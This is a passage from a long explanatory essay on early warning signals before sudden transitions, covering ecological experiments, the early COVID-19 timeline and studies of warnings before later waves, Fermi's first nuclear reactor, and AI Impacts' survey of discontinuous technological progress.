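Disease records usually lack a comparison system that nobody is pushing towards a threshold, but an experiment can include one. *Early warning signals* describes an experiment that Carpenter and colleagues published in 2011. They introduced a predator into a lake to push its food web into a sudden shift, and used a neighbouring lake as a control. In lakes like these, adult fish eat the competitors of their own young, so having more adults helps the young survive and later leads to still more adults. This kind of feedback can produce two stable states. The team observed the warning signals that theory predicts. If hot weather or a storm had caused them, they should have appeared in the control lake too.

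Similar warning signs appeared in smaller experiments. In one, researchers cut the food supply of a population of water fleas until deaths outnumbered births, and both variation and autocorrelation rose before the population collapsed. This is mathematically the same kind of transition as an infection passing R = 1, but in reverse. Yeast and cyanobacteria also recovered more slowly from disturbances as their populations approached collapse.

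In each case the researchers chose a system that they already expected to tip and knew which quantity to change. *Early warning signals* takes the experiments as proof that the signals exist outside models, but says it is too early to rely on them in unfamiliar systems. Ordinary monitoring is a harder test, and O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) found that the signals were of limited use in data from real lakes (*Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*).

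### The published record

In *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (2024), Dakos, Boulton and colleagues screened 887 publications and found 229 that applied warning signals to real data. Of these, 67.8% reported success, 24.7% mixed results, 4.8% inconclusive results and only 3.4% failure.

Dakos and colleagues treat this ratio with caution. Many of the studies used simple laboratory systems, most looked back at a shift the researchers already knew about, and journals tend to favour positive results. The choice of indicators also looks suspicious. The review found 65 indicators, 44 of which appeared only once. The rarely used ones nearly always succeeded, while variance and autocorrelation, which many teams have tried, gave varied results. We would expect this pattern if researchers sometimes adjusted an indicator until it fitted their case.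 Some specialised indicators may work better, but a single success is not enough to show that.

The percentages also count papers, so they do not give the probability that a particular warning is correct. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* comes closer to measuring that. It reports that variability in financial markets rose before every known crash, but also on seven occasions when no crash followed. Since the markets did not slow down, the rising variability probably came from stronger disturbances.

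In *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) review lakes, reefs, grasslands, forests and fisheries. They find both successes and failures, depending on data quality and the cause of the shift, but give no overall count. They call the signals "necessary but not sufficient" for an approaching transition. "Not sufficient" seems right, but "necessary" is too strong, since the same review describes transitions that happen without the system slowing down first.

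### Why the signals fail

Random disturbances can tip a system before its driver reaches the threshold. *Early warning signals* cites an analysis of 25 abrupt climate changes during the last ice age, in which ice cores showed no slowing down beforehand. The analysis attributed the changes to chance fluctuations in the climate, though a later study disagreed. An infection below R = 1 is less vulnerable to such disturbances, because even an unusually long chain of cases eventually dies out. But at R = 0.95 such a chain can run to hundreds of cases, and a hospital would have trouble telling it from the start of an epidemic.

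A second problem arises when the driver changes faster than the system recovers. Suppose R climbs from 0.9 to 1 in ten weeks. The return time is already 50 days at the start and ten times as long at R = 0.99, so R reaches the threshold before the case counts can show that recovery has slowed. This is why the signals in Niger weakened when R rose quickly. In the extreme case, a virus jumps from animals to people and immediately spreads easily among them. R is above 1 from the first human case, and Brett and Rohani accept that no analysis of trends in past cases could foresee the outbreak.

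A system can also tip because conditions change too quickly. A waiter can carry a full tray at a brisk walk if he speeds up gently, but he spills the drinks if he starts with a jerk. Dakos and colleagues think this kind of tipping might still give some warning.

Poor data can hide a warning signal or create a false one. Suppose a town has R = 0.9 and an average of 20 infected people, with a variance of 200. If the clinic detected everyone, counts a week apart would have an autocorrelation of 0.87. If it has only a 10% chance of detecting each infected person each week, chance variation in the number detected adds noise, and the autocorrelation falls to about 0.46. If the clinic then improves its detection rate to 50%, the autocorrelation rises to about 0.79, as if the town were approaching an epidemic, although R has not changed.

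Dakos and colleagues describe a similar error with satellites, where a more accurate sensor raises autocorrelation but lowers variance. The opposite movements reveal the error. Better detection of disease raises both statistics, so this check would not help the town. Harris and colleagues answer that theoretical studies find the signals surprisingly robust to imperfect reporting, and that the hospital at Kericho served a stable population. That is a fair defence of the Kericho result, but few surveillance systems stay the same for a decade.

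Slowing down can also occur without a transition. R might rise to 0.95 and then fall because a vaccination campaign begins, or it might rise and fall each year with the seasons. *Early warning signals* describes a model in which grazing pressure reduces a plant population smoothly, yet variance and autocorrelation still rise. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show these signals but never have a critical transition.

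The usual signals can also fail to appear before a collapse, even in fairly simple ecological models, as *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) shows. In its model of young fish, adult fish and their predators, the signals appeared only when random disturbances struck the young alone, and then only in the numbers of young, so counts of adults would have given no warning. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes also describe *critical speeding up*, in which the valley around the stable state becomes narrower and steeper as the threshold approaches. Variance and autocorrelation then fall, and an observer waiting for them to rise would conclude that the system was becoming safer.

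The last failure is in how researchers choose their cases. Studying only known collapses risks the prosecutor's fallacy that Boettiger and Hastings described, since collapses caused by chance can show the same signs. Kericho is open to this objection because Harris and colleagues chose it for its outbreak. The whooping cough study is much less open to it because it includes the 12 states without a resurgence. False alarms are also easiest to see in that study. A partial remedy is to fit two models to the same record, one with deteriorating conditions and one with stable conditions, and see which explains it better. According to *Early warning signals*, this misleads less often than looking for a trend in variance or autocorrelation.

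### What defenders of the signals say

Defenders accept most of these failures but argue that critics expect the wrong thing from the method. On noise, Dakos and colleagues reply that a system close to its threshold needs a smaller push to tip it, so slowing down can show that tipping has become more likely even if the timing depends on chance. They also propose using the signals to compare places. A health ministry with enough vaccine for five districts could send it to the five that recover most slowly from small outbreaks, without knowing how close each is to R = 1. This seems the most practical use, although differences in reporting between districts could distort the ranking.

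Evers, Borsboom and colleagues (2024), in *Early warning signals of complex critical transitions in deterministic dynamics*, argue that the signals can work even without critical slowing down. They simulated four competing species with no random disturbances and changed the strength of competition. The populations moved through cycles and chaos, and the statistics gave useful warning of most transitions because the size and shape of the fluctuations changed beforehand. But different transitions changed the statistics in different ways, so they conclude that no universal signature exists. An observer would still need to know roughly what kind of change to expect.

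Harris and colleagues suggest treating an alarm as a reason to investigate. At Kericho, rising autocorrelation could have prompted doctors to test whether chloroquine still worked, and a false alarm would have meant an unnecessary round of drug tests. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* similarly recommends using the signals to generate hypotheses. Many false alarms are acceptable if the follow-up test is cheap and somebody knows what to test for.

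Nearly all of this evidence is retrospective. Tredennick and colleagues say the definitive test would be to record forecasts of returning diseases before anyone knows the outcome, then score them as new cases come in.

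## COVID-19 in early 2020

SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, was already well above its threshold when people outside Wuhan first heard of it. Nobody was immune, and each case infected two or three other people on average, so health authorities had no chance to observe R rising gradually towards 1. For this reason, O'Brien and Clements (2021), in *Early warning signal reliability varies with COVID-19 waves*, expect no critical slowing down before the first wave. The signs visible in January and February 2020 were early cases in an epidemic that had already begun.

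### From the first notice to the lockdowns

On 31 December 2019 Wuhan's health commission published a notice of 27 pneumonia cases with no known cause, according to a Chinese government white paper cited in *The impact of Public Health Emergency (PHE) on the news dissemination strength*. The World Health Organization's office in China found the notice on the commission's website that day. According to the timeline in WHO (2020), the organization alerted all its member states and issued its first public bulletin on 5 January. On 9 January it reported that Chinese authorities had identified a new coronavirus. Thailand confirmed the first case outside China on 13 January, in a traveller from Wuhan.

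It took longer to establish whether the virus passed between people. On 14 January, when China had 41 confirmed cases, WHO told a press briefing that limited spread between people was "certainly possible", and tweeted that Chinese investigators had found "no clear evidence" of it. That day, according to the Lowy Institute's *Timeline of China’s COVID-19 Response*, Chinese health officials warned in a closed conference call of a major public health event. By 21 January health workers had caught the virus, and WHO's regional office said it was now very clear that at least some transmission between people was occurring.

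China closed off Wuhan on 23 January. The same day, WHO's emergency committee published a preliminary estimate that each case infected between 1.4 and 2.5 others. This estimate measured the epidemic's driver, and even its lowest value was above the threshold of one. The committee was still evenly divided on whether to declare an international emergency. Several members thought they had too little information for a yes-or-no decision with no intermediate level of warning.

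The committee met again on 30 January, and WHO declared the emergency. There were then 98 cases and no deaths in 18 countries outside China, and only eight of those cases, in four countries, suggested transmission outside China. By 4 February there were 176 cases outside China, and the Director-General told governments that they had a "window of opportunity". The worldwide count passed 100,000 on 7 March. WHO called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, citing both the spread of the disease and "alarming levels of inaction". *How Taiwan, a non-WHO member, takes actions in response to COVID-19* (Su and Han, 2020) put the totals a day later at 125,260 cases and 4,613 deaths.

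Italy announced a national lockdown on 9 March, Spain on 14 March, France on 16 March and Britain on 23 March. By then, 174 countries, territories and areas had travel restrictions, according to *Canada’s response to international travel during COVID-19 pandemic*.

The lead time therefore depended on where people lived. People in Wuhan had 23 days between the first public notice and their lockdown, while people in London had 83. For the last 60 of those days, Londoners also had the closure of Wuhan as a warning, which was a much clearer sign than a notice about 27 patients.

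### How growth and delay hide an epidemic

Suppose that infections double every three days. In 30 days they double ten times, so 100 infections become

100 × 2¹⁰ = 102,400

On day 15, halfway through the month, there are still only 3,200 cases. Someone who sees 100 cases become 200 in three days, and expects another 100 every three days, will predict 1,100 cases at the end of the month, which is too low by a factor of about 90. Psychologists use the term *exponential growth bias* for this tendency to underestimate compounding. They have studied it since the 1970s by asking people to continue a growing series of numbers, and the guesses are typically far too low.

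Even a health ministry that avoids this mistake works from old numbers. An infected person takes several days to fall ill, more days may pass before a test, and the laboratory and the statistical office add their own delays. If the total is ten days, infections have meanwhile multiplied by

2^(10/3) ≈ 10

When 100 cases have been reported, about 1,000 people have therefore been infected, even if testing eventually finds all of them. If testing finds only one in five, the number is about 5,000. If a lockdown stopped all transmission immediately, the reported total would still rise tenfold over the next ten days, so the lockdown would at first appear to have failed.

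These figures depend heavily on the doubling time. WHO's worldwide count went from 100,000 on 7 March to more than a million on 4 April, which implies a doubling time of about eight days. At that rate, cases grow by a factor of a little over two during a ten-day delay. But the worldwide count included China, where the outbreak had largely subsided, and countries under lockdown. A city at the start of its outbreak could have a doubling time much closer to three days.

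### Why the first cases were ambiguous

Forty-one cases in one city could have arisen with or without much spread between people. Each patient might have caught the virus from an animal at the same market, in which case R between people could be close to zero, or a few might have caught it there and infected the rest. On 14 January WHO still listed a common source among the things to investigate. Infected health workers were better evidence of spread between people than a larger count would have been, because they had probably caught the virus from their patients.

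A second difficulty is that people differ greatly in how many others they infect. Epidemiologists describe this with a dispersion parameter k, where a smaller k means more variation. Some early estimates for COVID-19 put k near 0.1. At that value, the most infectious tenth of cases cause about 80% of infections, and most cases cause none.

Let q be the probability that an outbreak started by one infected traveller dies out by itself. It does so only if every chain started by the people whom the traveller infects also dies out, and each of those chains has the same probability q of doing so. In the standard model this gives

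q = (1 + R(1 − q)/k)^(−k)

With R = 2.5 and k = 0.1, the solution is q ≈ 0.86, so a virus capable of causing a pandemic can arrive in a city with one infected traveller and die out about six times out of seven. About 72% of infected travellers infect nobody, and another 14% start a chain that soon ends. If everyone were equally infectious, q would be about 0.11.

The city's doctors can learn very little from one infected traveller who infects nobody. With the same k, about 84% of travellers would infect nobody if the virus had R = 0.5, which is too low to cause a large epidemic, compared with 72% if it had R = 2.5. One such traveller therefore multiplies the odds that the virus is the weaker one by only about 1.2, and ten in a row multiply them by only about four. On 30 January, 14 of the 18 countries with cases outside China had no evidence of local transmission, which was compatible with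 either virus. Some of those countries had also isolated their patients, and others had had little time to find further infections.

The chance of avoiding an outbreak falls quickly as more infected travellers arrive. If each introduction has a probability q = 0.86 of dying out, the probability that at least one takes hold is 53% with five introductions and 95% with 20. Outbreaks were hard to predict for any one city but much easier to predict for a continent with many flights from affected places.

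In January 2020, recent history also gave reasons to doubt that the new coronavirus would cause a pandemic. Two earlier coronavirus diseases had raised alarm without becoming pandemics. SARS, caused by a related virus, infected about 8,000 people in 2003 and killed nearly 800 before health authorities stopped it. MERS has infected some 2,500 people since 2012. In 2015, a single traveller started a MERS outbreak of 186 cases, nearly all in South Korea, which ended within months.

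But neither alarm was simply false. MERS spreads poorly between people outside hospitals, so its R is usually below 1. The R of SARS started well above 1, and isolating patients brought it down because they were most infectious when visibly ill. Whether isolation would also work against COVID-19 depended on whether people without symptoms could spread it. On 4 February, WHO staff said that such people might shed the virus but that more detailed studies were needed. On 2 April, after the lockdowns had begun, WHO reported evidence that people could transmit the virus before they developed symptoms.

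### What people predicted at the time

Many people later remembered having seen the pandemic coming, so dated statements are better evidence than memory. On 11 January Wang Guangfa of Peking University, a member of the expert group sent to Wuhan, said the spread was "controlled" and an epidemic "can be avoided", according to *Comparing the Scope and Efficacy of COVID-19 Response Strategies in 16 Countries*. On 15 January WHO said further cases in other countries were likely, and the United States and France confirmed their first cases within ten days. On 29 January WHO's Director-General said the small number of cases outside China could lead to a much larger outbreak. On 24 February a joint WHO-China mission warned that much of the world was "not yet ready, in mindset and materially" for the measures China had used.

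The warnings seem accurate in hindsight, but none gave a probability or a number of cases by a given date, so nobody can score them like weather forecasts. More exported cases would also have been likely in an outbreak that later faded, as SARS did.

Share prices give a rough idea of what investors expected. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, closed at a record high on 19 February, 27 days after China closed off Wuhan. It began to fall steeply on 24 February, after Italy had found outbreaks, and by 23 March it had lost about a third of its value. Prices also depend on interest rates and expected government support, so the February high cannot be converted into a probability of a pandemic. But investors had a strong incentive to read the public record carefully, and most of them seem not to have expected what happened in March.

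Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic* reports that an independent panel later concluded that the early evidence had justified precautionary action, which was not taken. Such action could be justified even if the evidence was still unclear in January. If infections double every three days, waiting a week for better evidence multiplies them by about five, while ordering tests and protective equipment for an epidemic that never arrives costs comparatively little. The argument is weaker for a national lockdown, because a false alarm would be very expensive.

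### Warning signals in later waves

The start of later waves fits the theory of fluctuation signals better. Lockdowns had pushed R below 1, and it rose back above 1 as people started meeting again. By then many countries also had months of daily case counts.

O'Brien and Clements tested the signals on daily cases from 24 countries. They combined variance, autocorrelation and skewness into one score and raised a warning when it stayed unusually high for two days in a row. In the United Kingdom, the score missed the first wave, gave 48 days' notice of the second and detected the third ten days late. On average, all the indicators they tried missed 62% of first waves, 27% of second waves and 22% of third waves. Late detections did not count as misses, so the low figure for third waves does not show that warnings came early. The combined score detected the third wave five days late on average.

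For first waves in Europe, the combined score gave an average of 26 days' notice, but that average covers only the waves for which it gave a warning, and it missed 78% of them. Growth alone makes case counts more variable, so rising variance during a first wave may only reflect growth that has already started. An earlier study found rising variance and autocorrelation before the first wave in seven of nine countries, but Delecroix and colleagues note that it reported neither lead times nor a false-alarm rate. Of the 37 studies in their review, only one reported false alarms.

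*Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave* (Dablander, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2022) reports 61 significant falls and only 22 significant rises across ten indicators calculated for 27 European countries. The theory predicts rises, and the second wave should have been its best case. No country had more than three rising indicators, and 11 had none, even though the analysis included data from after R had passed 1, which should have made rises easier to find.

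They attribute this to the first wave, which was still receding when R began to climb. The theory assumes a system that has settled down and is then pushed slowly towards its threshold. In their simulations, variance and autocorrelation rose before a second wave if R had stayed at 0.5 for 200 days. If it had stayed there for only 50 days, both fell at first, because the tail of the first wave was larger than the fluctuations that carry the signal.

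Proverbio, Kemp and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of early warning signals for disease re-emergence*, reached a compatible result by sorting second waves of COVID-19 in ten places according to how well they met the theory's assumptions. They scored how often an indicator's trend was stronger near the transition than long before it, so guessing would score 50%. Where R rose slowly or the noise fit the assumptions, variance scored 67 to 71%, depending on how they removed the underlying trend. In the remaining places it scored 9 to 20%, so it usually fell when it should have risen. The best lead time was five days, in Luxembourg, which had better data than most places could expect because it ran more than 70,000 tests a week for about 600,000 people.

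Simulations suggest that even these successes may be hard to repeat. In *Identifying COVID-19 peaks using early warning signals*, Looker, Rock and Dyson (2025) simulated 10,000 outbreaks in which contact between people gradually increased, and only 15% gave a signal before the threshold. The variance was better at predicting when waves would peak. Of 315 local areas in England, 271 gave a signal before their peak around Christmas 2020. Such a signal could help a hospital plan its beds, but it comes too late to warn of the wave itself. Looker and colleagues add that a signal doesn't show when a transition will come or what kind it will be.

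### Searching the internet for early cases

Another approach is to look for traces of illness that appear before official case counts. Stolerman, Clemente and colleagues (2023) did this for 97 American counties in *Using digital traces to build prospective and real-time county-level early warning systems*, drawing on Google searches, Twitter posts, doctors' searches for drug dosages and other sources. They defined an outbreak as starting when R rose above 1 and counted an alarm as early if it came up to six weeks before that. They compared their system with a simple rule that raised an alarm whenever weekly cases rose.

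| Method | Early warnings (of 367 outbreaks) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any weekly rise in cases | 337 (92%) | 617 |
| Searches for "How long does covid last?" | 237 (65%) | 374 |
| Combined online sources | 254 (69%) | 110 |

The simple rule missed almost nothing because its alarm was on nearly all the time. The Los Angeles Times' *How scientists trained computers to forecast COVID-19 outbreaks weeks ahead* attributes the simple rule's 92% to the machine-learning system, which gave fewer early warnings but far fewer false alarms. If we count only early warnings and false alarms, 70% of the combined system's alarms were correct, compared with 35% for the simple rule.

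Some of that success would come by chance. The six weeks before each tested outbreak add up to more than a fifth of the two-year study, so a random alarm would quite often have counted as early. Stolerman and colleagues also put 36 of the combined system's alarms in a separate category from false alarms because they preceded a milder rise in cases. Counting those as false lowers the share of correct alarms to about 64%. The system still seems clearly better than chance, and the alternatives were weak. Stolerman and colleagues cite an assessment that found most of the forecasts collected by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention failed to predict rapid changes reliably.

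Such scores also depend on what counts as an outbreak. Hicketier, Bach and colleagues (2025), in *Ensemble-labeling of infectious disease time series to evaluate early warning systems*, point out that nobody has a definitive list of COVID-19 outbreaks to test against. Another risk is choosing a method after seeing the results. *Phylogenomic early warning signals for SARS-CoV-2 epidemic waves* reports a test of 1.38 million combinations of settings for finding warning signals in the virus's family tree. About 3% gave a warning for each of seven British waves. One of the best gave an average of 5.4 days' warning, but with so many combinations and only seven waves, some would probably have done well by luck.

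Reporting delays shorten these leads further. Mellor, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance*, distinguish a lead that appears in the finished data from one that officials could have used at the time. If a signal runs two weeks ahead of hospital admissions but takes a week to reach the analyst, only one week is left, and the same delay could erase a five-day lead.

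None of these systems could have been ready for the first wave. Stolerman and colleagues trained theirs on each county's first outbreak and tested it only on later ones. Searches for how long COVID lasts were also unavailable as a signal until the disease had a name. In February 2020, a period some writers now compare with the present state of AI, a government's best evidence was what had already happened in Wuhan.

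## The first nuclear reactor and other technological jumps

In late 1942 a team of physicists in Chicago, led by Enrico Fermi, built the first nuclear reactor, a stack of graphite bricks with lumps of uranium inside, which they called a pile. As they built it, they measured its approach to a threshold much like R = 1. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases two or three more neutrons. Each of these may split another atom, escape from the pile or be absorbed by some other material. On average, each neutron leads to k neutrons in the next generation, and the reaction sustains itself only if k reaches 1.

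The driver was the size of the pile. Neutrons escape through the surface but split atoms throughout the volume, so a larger pile loses a smaller share of them. Each new layer of bricks therefore raised k a little.

### Predicting the layer

Uranium emits a few neutrons by itself, and each of them starts a chain. Below the threshold, the average chain contains 1/(1 − k) neutrons, by the same sum that gives the average size of an outbreak. This total climbs so steeply near the threshold that it is hard to judge by eye where it will become infinite. Its inverse, 1 − k, simply falls to zero. Suppose that each layer adds 0.01 to k:

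| Layer | k | Neutrons per chain | Inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 51 | 0.95 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 55 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 |

On a graph, the inverses lie on a straight line that reaches zero at layer 56. The physicists could draw such a line without knowing k. If a counter reads 200 at layer 46 and 400 at layer 51, the inverse has halved in five layers, so it should reach zero in another five.

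Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, reports that the team left indium foil near the centre of the real pile every night and measured its radioactivity the next morning. The foil gave 42 counts a minute at layer 15, 470 at layer 36, 4,400 at layer 51 and 12,400 at layer 54. Some of this increase came from the pile's growing size, so Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the count. The result fell from 390 at layer 15 to 149 at layer 36, 25 at layer 51 and 9.5 at layer 54, and the curve reached zero at about layer 56. The team stopped at layer 57, where the count no longer settled at any value and k was about 1.0006.

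Fermi's points lie on a curve, so extending a straight line through two of them would have given a different estimate at each stage. A line through the values for layers 15 and 25 reaches zero at about layer 48. One through layers 36 and 45 gives 53, and one through layers 51 and 54 gives 56. The early estimates would have been up to eight layers too low, which is the safe direction because the warning would have come early.

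Atomic Archive's *Computations Forecast Success* says that Fermi predicted the critical point "almost to the exact brick" days before the pile was finished. That is probably an exaggeration, because Fermi's own figures locate the threshold only to within about a layer, and a layer averaged some 700 of the pile's roughly 40,000 bricks. Even so, very few warnings of a sudden change have been as accurate.

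The pile also showed critical slowing down. The team controlled it with strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. When one strip was a centimetre from the position at which k equalled 1, the neutron count took about four hours to settle, and even longer when the strip was closer. Below the threshold, a reading taken before the count settled would have been too low and made the pile seem safer than it was.

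### Why the warning was good, and who received it

Fermi's team knew the theory and had tested the materials. Nuclear Museum's *Chicago Pile-1* (2016) dates the first experiments with piles, at Columbia University, to 1939. In an account reproduced by the Nuclear Museum, Fermi recalls that physicists built and tested 30 piles too small to sustain a reaction before they planned the full-sized one. From such tests they estimated that k in an infinitely large pile would be about 1.03 to 1.07, depending on the materials. Results from the finished pile suggested that these estimates were too low by only 0.003 or 0.004.

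The team also controlled the only driver, since the pile grew only when they added bricks. Near the end, each layer raised k by only about 0.001. Well before the critical layer, the team inserted cadmium strips, any one of which could hold the reaction below the threshold, and took them out once a day to measure. On the evening of 1 December, after the last layer, Walter Zinn and Herbert Anderson found that the pile would start if they withdrew the strips. They locked the strips in place and left the start for the next day, when Fermi and the others could be present.

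Even past the threshold, the physicists had time to react. With all the cadmium out, the reaction took about a minute to double, because a small share of the neutrons emerge some seconds after an atom splits. Without these delayed neutrons, it would have doubled in a second or two. The physicists could not have arranged this property of uranium or predicted it from any general argument about sudden change.

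Health officials in January 2020 had none of these advantages, and nobody could pause COVID-19 overnight to take a measurement.

The public in Chicago saw nothing. The pile stood in a disused rackets court under a university sports stadium, behind guards and a cloth envelope that hid all but one side. On 12 December the team limited its power to about 200 watts to keep radiation outside the building well below the accepted dose. They measured that radiation on the pavements of Ellis Street, where passers-by could not notice it. Until the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, 32 months after the pile started, most people had not heard that a chain reaction was possible. The government declassified Fermi's report in November 1951.

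Insiders, by contrast, acted before they had proof. According to Atomic Archive, the government was already negotiating with the chemical company DuPont for a $350 million plant based on the untested pile. At least one outsider also guessed what was happening. In April 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that the work had become secret. He was right, but he could not tell from the gap in the journals how far the Americans had got.

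### A survey of technological jumps

The pile is a single case, and a famous success. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked at technology more widely in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). The group collected about 90 suggestions of abrupt progress, many of them from questions on Facebook and Quora and from personal contacts (AI Impacts, 2019). It then investigated 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages.

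The survey measures a jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, a new machine reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump large if it exceeds 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that no plausible continuation would have reached the new value.

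Of the 38 trends, 15 had at least one large jump and 12 had one that was also robust. Ten events caused the large, robust jumps, including these seven:

| Year | Event | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message | about 2,100 |
| 1858 | SS *Great Eastern* | Size of ship | about 400 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
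| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| 1987 | The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Particle accelerators, transatlantic bandwidth and the ratings of chess programs showed no jump of even ten years.

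A jump in this sense could not have been predicted from the old trend, but there may have been other warning signs. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of aircraft. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record ocean liner six years later. Aircraft then became faster every year, but this did not affect the transatlantic record because no plane could fly the roughly 1,600 miles nonstop. The first plane to do so, in 1919, crossed about four times as fast as the fastest liner. The crossing record did not reflect the previous 16 years of progress, but anyone could have followed that progress by reading about aircraft.

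The missile was even more predictable. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so its range depends on its speed. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at 45° covers a distance d at an average ground speed of

√(gd/2)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For 1,600 miles, this is about 3,600 metres per second, or 7,000 knots. The record for carrying a weapon across the Atlantic stood at 288 knots, so the first missile to get across at all had to be about 24 times as fast. Grace concludes that someone watching the range of rockets increase could have forecast the jump.

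Other technological jumps came with different kinds of warning. In 1986 researchers found a new type of superconductor that worked at about 35 degrees above absolute zero. That temperature was close to the existing trend, but physicists were surprised that the material was a ceramic. The following year a related ceramic worked at over 90 degrees. The 1986 material was an early example that appeared about a year before the jump to 90 degrees, although nobody could have been sure that a better one would follow.

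The Paris Gun, which shelled Paris from 75 miles away, seems to have had no technical precursor. Grace suggests that such a gun had been feasible for some time but not worth building until Germany wanted a weapon to frighten Parisians. If so, anyone trying to predict the gun would have had to foresee a decision by the German army.

### The explosive power of nuclear weapons

In the thousand years or so before 1945, the power of explosives per kilogram rose from about half that of TNT to about twice. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT per kilogram. The earlier trend implies a doubling every 600 years or so. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about 11 doublings, or roughly 7,000 years at that rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* still gives more than 3,000 years if it assumes steady linear growth or leaves out early gunpowder.

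AI Impacts attributes the jump mainly to the kind of energy released, rather than to the threshold involved in a chain reaction. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, notes that nuclear reactions typically release about 100,000 times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, with almost nothing in between. Even a crude nuclear bomb that wasted most of its uranium would have far surpassed TNT. This is an exception to the rule that slightly worse versions come first, because no slightly worse explosive was available to build.

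The jump also seems to disappear when explosives are compared by cost per unit of energy. In 2014 prices, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920. The same explosive energy from an additional atomic bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800, or $111,000 including a share of the whole programme's cost. These estimates are rough, and the TNT figure covers only the explosive, not the rest of the bomb.

In 1944, a chart of explosive power would have given no warning of the atomic bomb. But Fermi's team had known since December 1942 that a chain reaction worked, so secrecy was the main reason others couldn't see the progress.

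### Objections to the survey

AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its figure of 12 out of 38 cannot be the rate for technology in general. It calls this figure a loose upper bound. Some trends may have had further jumps in periods it did not examine, but how it chose the trends probably matters more. The trends also overlap. Four of the ten events come from three closely related measures of speed across the Atlantic, and three measures of structure height all include the same Egyptian pyramid.

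The size of a jump depends on which curve the analyst draws through the earlier data. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any previous ship, which is 400 years of progress if ships had been growing linearly or exponentially. But the warships that AI Impacts used for comparison had been growing faster than exponentially, and extending their curve shrinks the jump to 11 or 13 years. That curve would have led to infinitely large ships within a decade or two, so few shipbuilders would have relied on it. The size of a jump also depends on what is measured. The 1858 telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

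Jumps were most common in features that are not the main purpose of a product, such as the size of a ship. The *Great Eastern*, for example, was a jump in ship size and an impressive feat of engineering, but it lost money for years. The 16 trends in such features averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. This supports Christiano's argument that when people compete to improve the same thing, they leave fewer large gains for someone to find at once.

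AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also excludes measures that start from zero, because the first example of anything is an infinite jump by this method. This is reasonable for counting jumps, but it leaves out much of what people mean by a breakthrough, such as the first powered flight. The survey suggests that large departures from a trend are uncommon but do happen, and Grace found them more common than she had expected.

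### The steam engine

Steam power is the standard example of a transformative technology that arrived in weak early versions. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698. It filled a vessel with steam and then cooled the vessel, creating a vacuum that sucked up water. Suction cannot lift water more than about ten metres, and the boilers of the time could not safely hold enough pressure to push it much higher, so the pump was of little use in deep mines.

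Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 used the vacuum to pull down a piston, which worked a separate pump at the bottom of the mine. It turned only about 0.5% of the energy in its coal into useful work, largely because each stroke cooled the cylinder and the next had to reheat it. By the early 1770s John Smeaton had raised this to about 1% with better workmanship and proportions. James Watt condensed the steam in a separate vessel so the cylinder stayed hot, and his engines, on sale from 1776, soon reached nearly 3%. To lift a tonne of water 50 metres, Newcomen's engine burned about 3.3 kilograms of coal, Smeaton's 1.6 and Watt's about 0.6.

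Newcomen's engine used a lot of fuel, but it sold because coal mines had plenty of coal too poor to sell. A mine owner in 1720 could therefore have watched a working steam engine more than 50 years before Watt's went on sale. Christiano's argument implies that weak predecessors like this will exist, but a technology can have them and still depart sharply from its trend. Steam engine efficiency had taken about 60 years to double before Watt nearly tripled it in a few years, which by AI Impacts' method is a jump of roughly 80 years of progress at the earlier rate.

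The early engines also gave little indication of how steam would affect the economy, or when. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that steam added almost nothing to British productivity growth before 1830, more than a century after Newcomen's engine. Many other technologies that started out weak never improved much. In the 1840s several railways tried to pull trains with air pressure from a pipe between the rails. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built one in Devon and abandoned it after about a year. Treating every weak but working machine as the next steam engine would have produced many false alarms.

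### When people wait for one another

A technology can be ready for years before people adopt it, and then spread quickly. One reason is that some products, such as a messaging service, are worth having only if enough other people use them. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of decisions that depend on what other people do, with a riot as his main example. In the model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person does.

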